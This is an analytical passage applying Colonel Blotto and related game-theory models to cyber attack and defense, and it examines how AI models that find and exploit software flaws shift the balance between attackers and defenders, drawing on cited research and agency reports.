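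All these models place the fronts side by side. Network designers can also place them one behind another, so that the attacker has to get through every one. *Resource allocation in two-layered cyber-defense* (Atkinson and Kress, 2023) studies a common arrangement in which an outer layer faces the internet and an inner layer protects the sensitive files. Each layer is a front, and the resources are money and skilled staff. At each layer, the attacker tries to break in before the defender detects the attack. Each side needs a random amount of time, which is shorter on average when that side commits more resources. This produces a version of the lottery rule.

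In equilibrium both sides divide their resources in the same proportions. If they are equally effective at both layers, each side puts half its resources on each layer, and the attacker gets through both a quarter of the time. With ten such layers, the attacker would succeed about once in a thousand tries. If the ten were instead side by side, so that one breach was enough, the defender would hold all of them only about once in a thousand tries under the same rule and budgets.

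If the attacker is more effective at one layer, both sides shift resources toward the other layer. For example, if the attacker is three times as effective as the defender at the outer layer and equally effective at the inner one, each side puts a third of its resources on the outer layer, and the attacker wins 37.5 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that effort spent on one layer does not help with the next. If the attackers can use the same people and tools at full strength on both, their chance of success against an equally effective defender rises from 25 to 44 percent. Atkinson and Kress used no attack data to estimate these quantities, which they say are typically classified. They suggest collecting data from experiments or hacking competitions.

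In another example from the paper, an employee emails a sensitive file home to work on, which leaves a copy on the mail server in the outer layer. If there is a 20 percent chance that the attacker finds what they want there, both sides should move from an even split of their resources to 60 percent on the outer layer, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 25 to 30 percent. If the file is certain to be there, the inner layer no longer matters and the attacker's chance of success is 50 percent.

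## What AI changes, and whether the results still apply

If AI doubled the force of both attacker and defender, the outcome of classic Blotto would not change. Each player could double the amount it sends to each front, and the same side would win each front as before. With ten equal fronts, 200 units against 100 win 7.5 fronts on average, the same as 100 against 50. For a given set of fronts, only the budget ratio matters. Paarporn and Marden point out that in General Lotto, the number of fronts doesn't matter either.

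The property holds for most of the variants too. Doubling both budgets cancels out of the weakest-link formula, and doubling both efforts doesn't change either side's chance under the lottery rule. By this reasoning, AI matters only if one side gains more from it than the other. Suppose AI raises the weaker side's budget from 50 units to 100 and the stronger side's from 100 to 150. The ratio then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the weaker side wins 3.3 fronts on average instead of 2.5.

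Nobody has a general answer on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and considered how AI might change each. One argument for offense is that attackers choose whom to strike and when, and one for defense is that defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens in them. Lohn concluded that the field is too varied for a single verdict. A summary from CSET, the Georgetown University center where he works, says defenders could gain the advantage if AI took over work that now overwhelms them and they used their power to delay attackers. CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed", and it depends on the AI being reliable and on defenders keeping up with faster discoveries.

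### When equal gains do matter

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found instead that equal increases on both sides can first help the attacker and then the defender. They built one model of a ground invasion and another of the search for software flaws. They write in a footnote that the invasion model "resembles but is distinct from" Blotto. The important difference here is that both models, unlike Blotto, limit how much effort a single front can usefully absorb.

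The software model concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows and the defender does not. A system has *N* flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, measured in expected finds, the attacker can expect

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

zero-days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed *N*. The rest is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. With 10 flaws and an effort of 2 on each side, the attacker expects 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. At an effort of 5 each, the figure is 2.5. At 8 it is back to 1.6, and at 10 it is zero.

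When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort helps the attacker. As the search goes on, the defender approaches saturation, where every flaw is covered, and the attacker runs out of gaps. This requires a finite attack surface (all the points where a system could be attacked) and a defender able to cover all of it. Defense must also have the local advantage, meaning that a flaw known to both sides is useless to the attacker. For simplicity, the formula also assumes that the two sides' finds are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain.

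New flaws may limit how much defenders benefit in the long run, since CSET expects AI to make the digital world larger and more complex. If the number of flaws doubles along with both sides' effort, the budget-ratio property holds again. With 20 flaws and an effort of 10 on each side, the attacker expects 5 zero-days, a quarter of the total, which is the same share as with 10 flaws and an effort of 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders benefit in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

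The formula also counts zero-days, but a single one may be enough for the attacker. The last column below is a simple calculation that is not in the paper. It assumes that the number of the 10 flaws each side finds equals its effort.

| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

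The average falls steadily after 5, but the chance of at least one zero-day barely changes until the defender has found almost every flaw. A defender with a weakest-link objective therefore gains little from getting close to saturation, unless other protections still work when an attacker exploits a remaining flaw.

Overlapping discoveries would help more. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders gain when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that automated searches may overlap more than human ones. In the extreme case, both sides run the same AI model and find the same flaws in the same order. If they also put in equal effort, the attacker has no zero-days, however great that effort is.

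Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser gives some evidence of how far defenders are from saturation. In 2026 Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and used it to find and fix 271 flaws before the model's public release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was roughly ten times the number Mozilla had found with the previous model. This is a large gain for defense, but it also means the earlier search had left most of those flaws in place, and nobody knows how many the later search missed.

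### The same model for both sides

After finding a flaw, the attacker must still build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The defender must build a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues model this as a race in which each step has some chance of success each week, and better AI raises that chance. In their model, installation takes nine weeks after release, a figure based on industry data, and AI does not shorten it.

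Landolt and colleagues compared five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, giving both sides the same model each time. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. But the defender's total loss fell slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from one week's attack on a fully exposed flaw. On that measure, Blotto's prediction that equal gains cancel is nearly right.

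An attacker and a defender can also gain unequally from the same model. In their estimates, the weekly chance of building an exploit rises from 4 percent with GPT-4o to 26 percent with Mythos Preview, while the chance of building a patch rises from 9 to 31 percent. With GPT-4o, an attacker would need about 39 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit for it, and a defender would need about 35 weeks to release a patch. With Mythos Preview, the times are about 7 and 10 weeks, so the attacker now finishes first. In Blotto terms, giving both sides the same model has changed the ratio of their budgets.

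Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts and estimate these rates from test results, not attack data. Their calculations cover at most three flaws at a time.

They propose giving defenders new models first. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. The 24-week figure depends on an assumed cost of delaying the public release, so it is less reliable than the finding that a head start helps. When they varied the estimated rates, some head start was better than none in 80 to 95 percent of runs. Mozilla got its early access through such a program, Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

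A head start helps defenders less if they can't make full use of it. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported his warning but also noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, while attacks had not yet risen comparably.

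### Effort that counts more than once

In Blotto, a unit of force sent to one front is unavailable everywhere else. This limit doesn't hold for software, where one exploit can work against every unpatched copy of a program and one patch can protect every user who installs it. Exploits also spread between attackers. A conference abstract from Virus Bulletin describes a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR that criminals had used quietly for months. Within hours of its public disclosure in August 2023, several state-affiliated groups were using it too.

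Counting each flaw as a front, instead of each computer, removes part of the problem. Attackers then write one exploit for each front, the software maker writes one patch, and the game describes how each side divides its search for flaws. A hospital with thousands of machines to update has a different problem, but it also has a budget to divide, because each update takes staff time.

Computing power may be the best example of a Blotto budget. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the most capable AI needs a lot of computation. Defenders may be unable to afford to run it across their whole attack surface, while attackers can still afford to use it on one part. Skilled labor is also scarce. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported in December that some firms could not keep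 up with the rise in attacks, though not all firms agreed.

The limits on attackers may be loosening, since cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones have cut their costs. The version of the game in which each side buys force at a price fits this better than the version with fixed budgets. In the four-front auction example, where the prize is worth 40 to the attacker and 200 to the defender, halving the attacker's cost has the same effect as doubling its prize to 80, and raises the equilibrium chance of a breach from 40 to 69 percent. If the defender's cost also halves, the chance returns to 40 percent.

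### What each side can see

Blotto players commit their forces without seeing the other side's choice, but real attackers can probe a network first and aim for the gaps.

Patches also reveal flaws, because an attacker can compare a program before and after an update to find what the update fixed. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, the share of attacks that rely on such comparisons peaks at 21 percent with one flaw and 54 percent with two. idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), a press release about their work, cites a tracking site's estimate that the time from disclosure to attack fell from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Users who take nine weeks to install a patch are exposed for most of that time.

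A defender doesn't need complete secrecy, though. Paarporn and Marden describe a General Lotto game in which the defender places some forces visibly and hides the rest. The table applies their formula to a defender with 100 units and an attacker with 50.

| Visible units | Hidden units | Defender's average share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 65% |
| 75 | 25 | 70% |
| 50 | 50 | 73% |
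| 0 | 100 | 75% |

Hiding a quarter of the force recovers most of what the defender would lose if the whole force were visible. So firewalls and published patches can stay visible if the defender also has something like a monitoring team whose movements the attacker can't predict. The formula adds up the value of the fronts held, so the percentages don't apply to a network where the attacker needs only one breach.

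### Fronts missing from the list

Both players in Blotto know every front and what it is worth. AI makes the list of fronts uncertain because it can find new ones. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. New fronts can help a weaker attacker even in classic Blotto, and they always do when one breach is enough. Much depends on who finds the flaws, since the defender can close a front by finding and patching the flaw first.

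Mythos Preview also improved significantly on earlier models in simulated attacks with many steps, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the British government's AI Security Institute. But better test results need not mean more damage. Skeptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe.

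Attacks did increase later in the year, but on familiar fronts. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, an increase that Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes as spread across sectors. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. AI models had also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In these cases the defenders could have known about the fronts and had left them open. (Familiar attacks may also be easier to notice and report than new ones, so the sample could be skewed.)

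AI seems less likely to change the values of the fronts than the list of fronts itself. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Some versions of Blotto allow for players who are unsure of a front's value or the other side's budget. A front that a player doesn't know about is harder to include in Blotto, and the random search in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model handles it better.

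Defenders can also use AI to reduce the number of fronts they must defend. CSET suggests that AI could cut the number of network connections that need monitoring. Under the weakest-link formula, halving the number of fronts helps a defender exactly as much as doubling the budget.

### Many players and many rounds

Classic Blotto has one attacker, one defender and one round. Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulated a situation closer to ordinary crime, in which one attacker repeatedly attacks many targets with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An attack succeeds with probability 1 − *e*^(−*q*), where *q* is the attacker's AI level divided by the target's. Within a round only this ratio matters, so if the levels are equal, the attack has a 63 percent chance of success however advanced both sides are.

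Over many rounds, the attacker usually gains an advantage. Li and Liao think this is probably because their attacker learns from every target, while each target learns only from the attacks on itself. Their result therefore depends on defenders not sharing what they learn, but many real defenders share it through software vendors and government agencies.

Repetition also matters more when one breach is enough. In a game that adds up the fronts won, the expected total over twenty rounds is twenty times that of one round. A defender who has a 90 percent chance of holding every front in one round has only a 12 percent chance of doing so twenty times in a row, if the rounds are independent. The persistence that the NCSC describes therefore helps the attacker, even if no single attempt is better than before. The defender's best answer is to repair weaknesses between rounds, which a one-round game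 leaves out. Researchers have developed versions of Blotto with several stages and several players. Garfinkel and Dafoe used single-round models and expect that more rounds would not usually change the rise and fall they found, but they have not explored this in depth.

No one appears to have fitted a Blotto model to data on AI-enabled attacks. Paarporn and Marden still treat data-driven versions of the game as a direction for future research. Fitting one would require records of how much effort each side put into each front, including effort spent on failed attacks that defenders never noticed. Counts of attacks can't replace these records, because the number of attempts can rise while the fraction that succeed falls.
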